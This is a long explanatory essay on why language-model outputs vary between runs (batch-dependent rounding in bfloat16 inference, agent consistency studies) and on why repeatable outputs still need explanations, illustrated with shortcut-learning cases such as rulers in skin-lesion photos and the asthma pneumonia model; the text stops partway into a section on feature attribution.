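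A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4, depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. Working from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 at each step, so its total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, then rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010. The exact answer is 1012. Models commonly use the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two to three significant digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078, while adding the 1 before the 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

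The order of the additions depends on the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a chip that has two processing units and must add up four numbers for each request. With one request, the chip splits the four numbers between the units so that both have work, and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work for each unit to take whole requests and add each one's numbers from left to right. In the three-digit example, the same request would give 1010 when the server is quiet and 1000 when it is busy.

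Such differences usually have no effect, because the best token is well ahead of the runner-up. But near ties occur, and a long text has many chances for one. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. In an example from *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th token, which reversed the order of the top two. This is the smallest change bfloat16 can represent for numbers of that size, which are spaced 0.125 apart.

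The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step. The next token's scores after "have" differ from those after "know" by much more than a rounding error, so the rest of the two texts can be completely different.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the same input can give different outputs because the server is also handling other users' requests, which vary. Many accounts instead say that a GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order. The paper argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, because repeating the same multiplication on a GPU gives the same bits every time, and the calculations that produce text normally contain no step that depends on which unit finishes first. Given exactly the same set of requests,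 a server would give exactly the same outputs.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

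The researchers then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that do its arithmetic, with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical, which is strong evidence that batch effects caused the variation in this set-up. The figure of 80 applies to one prompt and one length of answer, and rounding errors would have fewer chances to change a shorter answer. The first divergence was harmless, because Queens is part of New York City.

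Outputs can also vary for reasons other than batch effects. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt at a time on Nvidia's H100 chip, so the batch could not vary, and still got two different texts in four runs. The variation stopped when they switched off one of Nvidia's standard software components.

Some of the changes affect a model's decisions. Qi and colleagues tested 188 queries that asked a model to call a function in another program, and for two of them the call changed with the batch. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but even a low rate adds up over many calls. If each call had an independent 1% chance of changing, an agent that makes 50 calls would make at least one different call in about 39% of repeats.

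### Twelve settings and a small mathematics test

Yuan and colleagues also changed the hardware, so their experiment tests reproducibility. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On one of the tests, the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the 12 settings of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero with 32-bit numbers.

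This model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so there are many places where two runs can diverge. The length of its answers to the same problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For the two models that answer without such reasoning, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 2 points.

The variation also depends on the size of the test. With 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. But researchers still compare models on small tests. If two groups tested this model on different machines, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 points (√2 × 9.15), and they might mistake that gap for the effect of a better method.

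A 32-bit number has 16 more binary digits of precision than a bfloat16 number, which makes its rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller, so they rarely change the outcome of a near tie. Even with 32-bit numbers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still varied by 0.12 points on the 500-problem test. Float16, which has only three more binary digits of precision than bfloat16, is less dependable. It reduced this model's standard deviation on AIME to 5.74 points, but the other reasoning model's standard deviation rose from 4.60 to 6.00.

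Calculating in 32 bits takes more computing power and memory. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing the model in 16 bits and converting its numbers to 32 bits only for the calculation. They recommend 32-bit arithmetic to anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise, they suggest running the test several times with random draws and reporting the average with error bars.

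### What it costs to get the same text

Making the arithmetic independent of the batch slows the model down, because no single order of addition is fastest for every batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a small model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-independent version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Later methods have reduced this slowdown. Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary fast kernels, but their system processes each prompt separately and then fills every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. In their example, one step of text generation took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for standard software and 88.4 for batch-independent kernels. Qi and colleagues protect only the requests that need repeatable outputs, by giving each a fixed place in a batch of fixed dimensions. The faster of their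 two methods added less than 1% to the latency of ordinary batching in the software library PyTorch.

Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already give a request the same result in any batch. Results vary when the serving software chooses kernels and their settings based on the batch. Their system, DETENT, finds the few values through which the batch affects these choices and fixes them before the server starts. Its latency per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal on two models, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times normal for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs.

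These ratios aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 ratio of 1.6 (42 seconds against 26), which compared total times for a set of requests on a different model. DETENT's small slowdown depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. In the worst case, running one kind of traffic with settings tuned for another took 4.17 times as long as running it with settings tuned for it. Still, the slowdown is now small enough that speed alone is a weak reason to refuse repeatability where it matters.

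The built-in modes also have gaps. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes the mode as a beta feature and lists the models for which developers have validated it. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared models' scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the software splits up a long prompt, and whether it reuses earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1, both vLLM configurations they tested in this mode gave identical bits throughout. With Gemma 3, all four configurations of vLLM's and SGLang's modes produced mismatches under every kind of variation. Qin and colleagues don't necessarily count these as bugs, because a mode designed to handle changing batches isn't guaranteed to handle the other variations. Their own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and they give a partly computer-checked mathematical proof for it.

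Few users would notice a mismatch in the last bit, but it can disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another calculates how to adjust the model. If the two round differently, the adjustments are based on slightly wrong probabilities. Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe known to collapse in bfloat16. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436; when the two programs' results matched bit for bit, it reached 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab kept a similar training run stable without matching bits, by using importance weighting to correct for the mismatch.

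### When the model behind a name changes

All of these methods make outputs repeatable within one installation. Zhao and colleagues do not promise repeatability across hardware types or software versions, and Xin and colleagues promise identical outputs only when the model, installation and fixed values are the same.

Users of a hosted model often can't keep the model itself the same. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions for a test. By the time they scored models, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left the older model out of their main results. A program that still requested the old model by name would have received answers from the new one without any change to its own code, and a batch-independent kernel can't correct for that.

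Hydari and Iqbal list other things that a seed can't control, such as a web page that has changed, a new row in a database or a tool that times out. To replay last spring's refusal, the airline needs the exact text the model received, including the fare rules and the customer's record as they stood that day. It also needs the tools' recorded responses, the seed, the serving software and the model itself. Many airlines would have only a log of the conversation, and those that rent the model from another company may be unable to keep a copy of the model.

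### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Many users don't need the same text every time, or even the same steps. They need the agent to do the job each time. An average success rate doesn't tell them whether it will. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of 100 tasks. The steady agent always fails the same ten tasks. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run. If someone runs every task five times, the results are very different:

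| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeed in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks that succeed in all five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Tasks that succeed in at least one run | 90% | 99.999% |

The 59% is 0.9⁵, the probability of succeeding in all five independent runs when each has a 90% chance of success. In general, if an agent succeeds on task t with probability pₜ, independently on each run, the expected share of tasks it succeeds on in all k runs is the average of pₜᵏ across tasks. Two agents with the same average pₜ can therefore have very different shares when k is more than one.

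In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that fails the same tasks every time much easier to manage than one whose failures vary between runs, because a company can find those tasks and add safeguards there. This works only if the tasks have something recognisable in common. If a company runs each task only once and can't predict the failures, two agents that each fail 10% of the time give it the same number of bad results.

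### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues tested how consistently AI agents behave, using two benchmarks and 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, with refunds, bookings and cancellations. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times.

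They score the consistency of outcomes as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady agent above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. With only five runs, chance looks a little like consistency, so the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeded by the toss of a coin would score 0.2 instead of 0. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, which is why the measure needs the success rate beside it.

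Consistency was low for all 15 models, and many agents that could solve a task did not solve it every time. They tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and the computation they used for the same task varied widely. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs can vary more.

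In one test, the researchers set a fifth of the tool calls to fail, for example with a timeout or a rejected login. In another, they changed the format of the data the tools returned. Most agents did almost as well as before in both tests. In a third test, they gave the agents each task in five paraphrases written by GPT-4o. Many models lost accuracy, though some coped with the rewording and the newest did somewhat better.

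Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures better than changes in wording. One possible reason is that a failed tool call usually produces an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas a paraphrase that causes a mistake produces no error message. The result also depends on GPT-4o's paraphrases preserving every detail of each task.

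The agents also rated their own confidence after each task. In the newer models, these ratings matched the success rate better on average. The ratings also became better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, and for some of the newest models they became worse. Newer models broke the airline's rules less often, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Over the two years, overall reliability rose slightly, much less than accuracy did. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

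This study shows that agents vary, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The study set the temperature to zero where possible and attributes the remaining variation to rounding and batch effects. But users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran on their providers' default settings, which may include random draws. The study also used only one agent program per benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small number. Companies have since released newer models than the 15 tested.

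### Easy questions, sixteen times each

Kelly and colleagues, at Google, tested more recent models. *Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families of four. Within a family, the names, the layout or the order of the clauses change, but the task stays the same. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times and calculated the probability that it would answer correctly in four runs of a question, and in four runs of all four questions in a family. These are the results for seven of the models:

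| Model | Single try | At least one of four runs | All four runs | All 16 runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
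| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 runs right in only 86% of families. Inconsistent answers explain only part of this difference, because a model that always fails one of the four questions in a family also fails the family. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

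GPT-6.2 Astra closely resembles the steady agent. If its failures had been independent, it would have got all 16 runs right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. Its chance of being right at least once in four runs was hardly higher than on a single try, so asking it again rarely helps. GPT-6 Luna is much more erratic, and a second attempt often succeeds after the first fails.

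Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one. This suggests that the models usually had the necessary skill but some detail of the question caused the failure. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about the position of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, so a vote among them would not have helped.

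Every one of these questions had been answered wrongly by at least one of the models used to build the test, so they aren't a fair sample of easy questions. In single attempts, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower rate than the best models achieved across all versions. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants or ask anyone the same question twice, so the results don't show whether people are more consistent than the models. The models ran on their default settings, so random sampling probably accounts for some of the variation between runs.

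### When variation helps

Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time does its job badly. Variation is also useful in search, if something can check the results. If the two agents above write fixes for software bugs and automatic tests show which fixes work, the erratic agent will solve practically every bug within five attempts, while the steady one will still solve only 90%. Even without a checker, a majority vote among three runs reduces the erratic agent's failure rate on yes-or-no questions from 10% to 2.8%. The steady agent's rate stays at 10% because it gives the same answer in all three runs.

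Disagreement between runs can also be a warning. If the airline's agent approves a refund in three runs out of five, the case is probably close, and the airline can pass it to a person. With batch-independent arithmetic, the agent would give the same answer all five times, which would make the decision look more certain than it is. The underlying scores would be just as close, and a trivial change in the customer's wording might still reverse the decision.

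A repeatable system also repeats its mistakes. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy their definition of determinism and still calculate the wrong scores. Suppose an agent misreads a fare rule that entitles 1,000 customers to a refund. If it misreads the rule every time, all 1,000 lose their money. If it does so in one case out of ten, about 100 do, and two customers who compare their letters may expose the error. But an engineer can reproduce the constant error and confirm that a correction has removed it. The occasional error is harder to test for, because five runs in a row will all be correct 59% of the time.

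Much of the conflict between variety and repeatability disappears if people ask to be able to replay a particular run, rather than for every run to be the same. Xin and colleagues had three models generate 512 answers each with random draws at a temperature of 1. They then replayed every answer bit for bit from its seed, even though the other requests in the batch had changed. With such a system, a writer can get a new draft from each new seed, and an investigator can recover any earlier draft from its recorded seed. Refund decisions need a stricter guarantee, because two customers with the same claim should get the same decision whatever the seed. For these decisions, the airline can set the temperature to zero, or have ordinary software apply the fare rule and leave only the wording of the letter to the model.

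## Why a repeatable output still needs an explanation

A thermometer stuck at 20 °C gives repeatable readings, and in a room at 20 °C they are also correct, but only by luck. If the heating fails and the room cools, the thermometer will still read 20 °C. Repeating the measurement in the warm room would not expose the defect, but a single reading in a cold room would.

An AI system can give the same correct output every time and still be right by luck. The argument for this has four premises and uses "rule" to mean the actual relationship between a system's inputs and outputs, whether or not anyone has written it down.

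1. Repeatability shows only that the input and the fixed conditions determine the output.
2. Many rules give the same outputs on all the inputs that anyone has tested.
3. Those rules give different outputs on other inputs.
4. In use, the system will receive some of those other inputs.

Repeatability alone doesn't justify trusting a deployed system. People also need evidence of which rule produces its outputs, and an explanation is one source of that evidence.

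The stuck thermometer is an extreme case of the first premise, because the room's temperature has no influence on the reading. The second premise can be shown by counting. Ten yes-or-no features of a parcel, such as whether it is shiny or has a logo, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If developers have tested 1,000 of these combinations, a rule can still give either answer, "box" or "bag", for each of the other 24, so 2²⁴ rules, almost 17 million, agree with every test result. The third premise follows because any two different rules must give different outputs for at least one combination.

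Only experiments, not counting, can show that training produces such different rules and that they differ on inputs that matter. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the system is used. If a system receives only inputs from the population its developers sampled, a good score on a large held-out test predicts its accuracy well, whatever rule it learned.

### A ruler in the photograph

Suppose two models classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or harmless, and each always gives the same output for the same photograph. The shape model uses the lesion's outline and correctly classifies 95% of malignant lesions and 95% of harmless ones at any hospital (the numbers here are invented). The ruler model labels a lesion malignant if the photograph includes a ruler and harmless if it doesn't. At the hospital where developers test both models, doctors place a ruler beside 95% of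 malignant lesions, to measure them, and beside 5% of harmless ones, so the ruler model also scores 95%.

At a second hospital, doctors include a ruler in photographs of a randomly chosen half of all lesions. The ruler model flags half of the malignant lesions and half of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 50%, while the shape model's is still 95%. At a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, the ruler model classifies all of them as malignant.

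A small experiment that changes the right feature can reveal more than a very large standard test. Another 10,000 photographs from the first hospital would not help developers choose between the two models, because both would again score about 95%. But if someone digitally adds a ruler to 20 photographs of harmless lesions, the ruler model will classify all 20 as malignant, while the shape model's answers will not change.

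### Fifty models from one recipe

Developers seldom get to compare several trained versions of a model, because they normally train one and keep it. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment in which Google researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set each network's starting numbers and the order of the training images.

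*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the fifty models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a spread of only about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, the spread was about 24 times as large. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Developers may have further requirements that the procedure doesn't enforce, so whether a model meets them can depend on chance.

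A spread 24 times as large is still only two or three percentage points, so the experiment is good evidence that models with equal scores can follow different rules, but weaker evidence that the difference is large enough to matter. The medical tests in the same study are closer to real use. The seed made more difference to how well models detected eye disease in images from a new type of camera than their ordinary scores suggested, and it had a similar effect on how well models recognised skin conditions in people with different skin types. The pattern persisted even in a larger model that had first trained on 300 million images.

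Making the training itself repeatable can hide all this, because a team that fixes its seed gets the same model every time and never sees the other 49.

### A copyright tag and an X-ray marker

In other cases, the training data themselves favour the wrong rule. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two models, a neural network and an older kind of classifier, that both recognised horses very well on a public set of 9,963 photographs. They used a program to mark the parts of an image that contributed most to each model's answer. These were the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier they were mostly in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

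When the researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the tag had raised the score on both.

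The neural network had also learned a shortcut. The software added a border to make each picture square, and in pictures of aeroplanes this border was usually plain blue sky. The network used the border to recognise aeroplanes, and changing how the software filled it strongly affected the network's answers.

Medical models have learned shortcuts too. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models like those that several groups had published early in the pandemic. The 408 training X-rays of Covid-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 of patients without Covid-19 came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. On X-rays from Spain, the models lost half their predictive performance.

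The models partly used the marker that shows which side of the patient is which, because its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the models' estimates moved toward the class of the image the new marker came from, and they moved more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop in performance. The performance of simpler models fell as much, and so did that of the original models when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays had signs of Covid-19 that a radiologist could see.

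DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. That conclusion assumes that shortcuts caused all of the loss on Spanish X-rays, although some of those images may simply have been harder. But the marker experiment shows directly that the models used a feature with no medical meaning. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says that the problem isn't limited to Covid-19 or to certain types of model, and that more data doesn't necessarily help.

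### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A model can also learn a pattern that is true but wrong for its purpose. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

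In the data, asthma patients with pneumonia died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is accurate, but if a hospital relies on it to send 1,000 of these patients home, 250 will die instead of 50.

No test on past records could have revealed this, because the patients in the test had received the same care. Testing at more hospitals wouldn't have helped if they also treated asthma patients this way. The hospital needed a rule for who would die at home. If asthma patients are the exception, the records fit that rule and a rule for who dies after the usual treatment equally well.

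The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They knew how to correct for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found, such as one that might make pregnancy look protective. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma rule too. That is very likely, but it is an inference from simpler models that had learned the rule from the same data.

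### Umbrellas in the sunshine

Newer models still use shortcuts. Yang and colleagues, whose 124 misleading questions included the one about ski poles, tested each suspected shortcut on generated pictures. To test whether an umbrella made models say it was raining, for instance, they would generate ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without. They kept the shortcut if the accuracy of at least one of three models differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two sets.

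This threshold is lenient. If the umbrella made no difference and a model got half of the pictures right, it would still do that much worse with the umbrella about 13% of the time by chance. At least one of three independent models would do so about 35% of the time. But 124 of the 194 suspected shortcuts (64%) passed, so most of them are probably real. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, correctly answered about 50% of the pictures with misleading features and 85% of ordinary ones.

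Telling GPT-4o to describe any misleading features before answering raised its score on the original questions only from 16% to 42%, about what guessing would achieve.

### Finding the rule by experiment

Even if people need evidence of the rule, they may be able to get it without an explanation. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) retells how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found out what Hans was doing. Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture. Pfungst discovered this without needing to know what went on in the horse's brain.

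The pasted tag, the swapped markers and the generated umbrellas are experiments of the same kind. They show that people can learn something about a model's rule without looking inside the model. If explaining an output means identifying which features produced it, and so what would change it, the result of such an experiment is a partial explanation. A demand for more, such as a description of the model's internal steps, doesn't follow from the four premises.

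In practice, though, an experiment only helps if somebody suspects the right feature. This is manageable when there are few inputs. The pneumonia data had 46 features per patient, so researchers could have changed each one in turn and watched the neural network's prediction. That would have revealed the asthma rule, and even checking all pairs of features would have taken only 1,035 combinations.

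A photograph has no such list, but a tool that highlights influential regions can suggest what to test, as it did for the horse pictures. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that a single image can be enough to expose a shortcut this way, although the organisers and participants of the competition that used these pictures had overlooked the tags for years. Even with the highlighting, Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the aeroplane borders when they inspected the pictures by hand, and found them only after a program had sorted the pictures into groups. Whether the tools describe the model correctly is a separate question.

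### Is tested reliability enough?

Some philosophers think reliability can justify trust without an explanation. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, call their version of this view computational reliabilism. They argue that if an AI system that calculates chemotherapy doses gives trustworthy results most of the time, medical staff are justified in believing its next result. Staff can establish its reliability by comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking whether they depend on arbitrary choices in the model, looking at the history of similar systems, and consulting experts.

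Durán and Jongsma also object to relying on explanations. If a second program produces a picture of which features influenced the first program's output, a doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect. Using a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

This objection applies to people who accept an explanation merely because it looks convincing, but it matters less if they treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it. The researchers who pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari didn't need to trust the program that had drawn their attention to the tag.

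Reliabilists also accept part of the argument about repeatability. Durán (2025) writes in *Beyond transparency* that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't occurred yet. The stuck thermometer has a perfect record in the warm room, but it isn't reliable in this sense. Both sides therefore agree that repeated success in old conditions can't show that a system will work in new ones, but they disagree about which evidence can.

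Durán applies this to a neural network from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an accuracy of about 95%. When its makers retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it hadn't simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that facial features can't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network is. But by his own definition, a network that was right in 95% of cases across an appropriate range would be reliable. A better objection is that a score on one set of photographs gives little reason to think this network is reliable.

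In a later version of the theory, set out in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability provides "defeasible reasons" to use a system's outputs, meaning reasons that new evidence can defeat. A hospital might reasonably trust the skin-lesion model because of its 95% score, and then have to stop trusting it when someone notices the rulers. Durán and Jongsma accept that transparency contributes to reliability. At one point they call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory doesn't require transparency.

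Medicine seems to strongly support trusting results without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations, for example when surgeons treated breast cancer with much more extensive operations than trials later showed were necessary. If nobody can explain the most accurate system, refusing to use it could lead to avoidable deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the view that preferring interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice". An earlier draft with the same title replies that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes. This matters because an accurate system can't help patients if doctors won't use it, though training doctors to trust it might also solve that problem.

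The comparison with aspirin has a more basic flaw. A drug trial measures the effect of a treatment by giving it to some patients and not to others, while an accuracy test on old records measures only whether predictions match what happened under the old treatment. A randomised trial of the pneumonia model could have revealed the danger to asthma patients without any explanation, but only after some had come to harm. Researchers found the danger in the readable rules before anyone used the model.

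Using a model that people can understand doesn't always mean giving up accuracy. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues built a readable model that adds up a score for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Its ROC-AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a method whose models are hard to read. Doctors could edit the readable model by removing the score for asthma. This would probably lower its test result slightly, because the asthma pattern is real in the records, but make it safer for deciding whom to admit.

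### Testing in more places

The simplest alternative to an explanation is to test in more conditions, just as a cold room exposes the stuck thermometer. Suppose one hospital in ten uses rulers at random. If developers test the skin-lesion model at n randomly chosen hospitals, the chance that they miss the problem is 0.9ⁿ. With five hospitals it is 59%, and with 29 it is below 5%. Unlike experiments on a suspected feature, this works even when developers have no idea what the problem might be. However, it requires a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model, and developers more often test at hospitals willing to share data.

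Wider testing can also miss shortcuts that work in many places. DeGrave and colleagues found that their models still used patients' positioning in the Spanish X-rays, and that similar networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If more men than women had Covid-19 everywhere, a model could raise its score at every hospital by recognising men.

Such a shortcut can do harm even if it makes the model right more often wherever anyone uses it. The model's accuracy then depends on a difference between the sexes that could disappear in the next wave of infections. The shortcut can also mislead a doctor who already knows that the patient is a man, because the doctor may treat the model's answer as evidence from the X-ray alone and so count the patient's sex twice. A higher score from more hospitals wouldn't reveal this.

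### When a proof can replace an explanation

For some systems, a proof can give people what they need without an explanation. If someone proves that, for every list, a sorting program returns the same numbers in increasing order, a user can trust the output without knowing which steps produced it. The fourth premise no longer applies, because the proof covers every input, including untested ones. The same is true of a learned controller with a verified Lyapunov function, within the limits of that proof.

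But a proof needs an exact statement of what the system should do. That takes one sentence for sorting, but nobody can write such a statement for recognising a malignant lesion, which is why developers train a model on examples. They could prove that a small change in brightness never changes the answer, and this would also be true of the ruler model, because it responds only to the ruler. They could also prove that the output repeats exactly, which would establish the first premise but not the other three.

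A simple backup, like the one in the Simplex architecture, is another way to manage without knowing a model's rule. It limits the harm from a wrong movement but not from a wrong diagnosis, because no simple program can detect that the diagnosis is wrong.

### A replay and a reason

Even a system that everyone has good reason to trust will sometimes be wrong, and the people it affects may be owed an explanation whether or not they doubt its general reliability. The European expert group's 2019 guidelines reflect this difference between reliability and explanation by listing reproducibility under technical robustness and safety, and explainability under transparency.

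The AI agent refused the airline customer's refund request. A replay from the stored records can confirm that the agent produced this refusal from this request and that nobody altered it afterwards. But a replay doesn't give the customer a reason she can dispute. If she learns that the agent refused because it treated her ticket as one bought through a travel agency, she can show that she bought it from the airline.

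An explanation is also not enough if investigators cannot reproduce the original decision. If the agent's answers vary and an investigator asks for an explanation in a new run, the agent may explain a decision that the customer never received.

Accident investigators also need both a repeatable output and an explanation of it. Suppose the warehouse's robot arm mistakes a heavy bag for a box, grips it badly and drops it on someone's foot. If the model answers "box" every time the stored image is replayed, a passing hardware error becomes an unlikely cause. But the replay doesn't show whether the warehouse should change the lamps, retrain the model or keep bags with a certain logo off the belt. To work that out, the investigator has to find what in the image led to the answer.

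Durán and Jongsma doubt that responsibility requires this much. Hospitals hold doctors responsible for how they use MRI results, even though the doctors don't fully understand the scanners, so the person responsible for a decision doesn't have to be able to explain the machine. But a scanner's makers can explain how it produces an image and what causes its typical errors, so a doctor can ask them about a puzzling scan, while there may be nobody who can explain a neural network's puzzling output.

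The airline could have a clerk decide the customer's case again from the beginning, without explaining the agent's refusal. That may be all she wants, but it doesn't help other customers who received the same wrong refusal and didn't complain. To find them, the airline has to know that the mistake concerned travel agencies, so that it can search its records for people with the same kind of ticket.

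## Whether the explanations themselves can be relied on

The explanation needs checking too. If the explanation is that the airline's agent refused refunds because the tickets were bought through travel agencies, but the real reason was the fare class, a search for travel-agency tickets will find the wrong customers. To support a claim of robustness, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that the features or steps it names did produce the output. It also has to be stable under irrelevant changes, such as running the explanation program a second time, and to predict what the system will do with untried inputs.

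An explanation can meet one of these demands and fail another. A program that prints "because of its shape" for every parcel gives perfectly stable explanations, but they are unfaithful if the model uses logos. Faithful explanations can vary a great deal from case to case if the model uses the logo when it is visible and the tape when it isn't. Someone who knew only that Clever Hans failed when his questioner didn't know the answer could have predicted his results while wrongly believing that he read minds.

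### How people produce explanations

Feature attribution gives each feature of an input a score for its influence on the output. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability that a parcel with reflective film and a logo is a bag. The probability would be 60% with only the logo, 20% with only the film, and 10% with neither.

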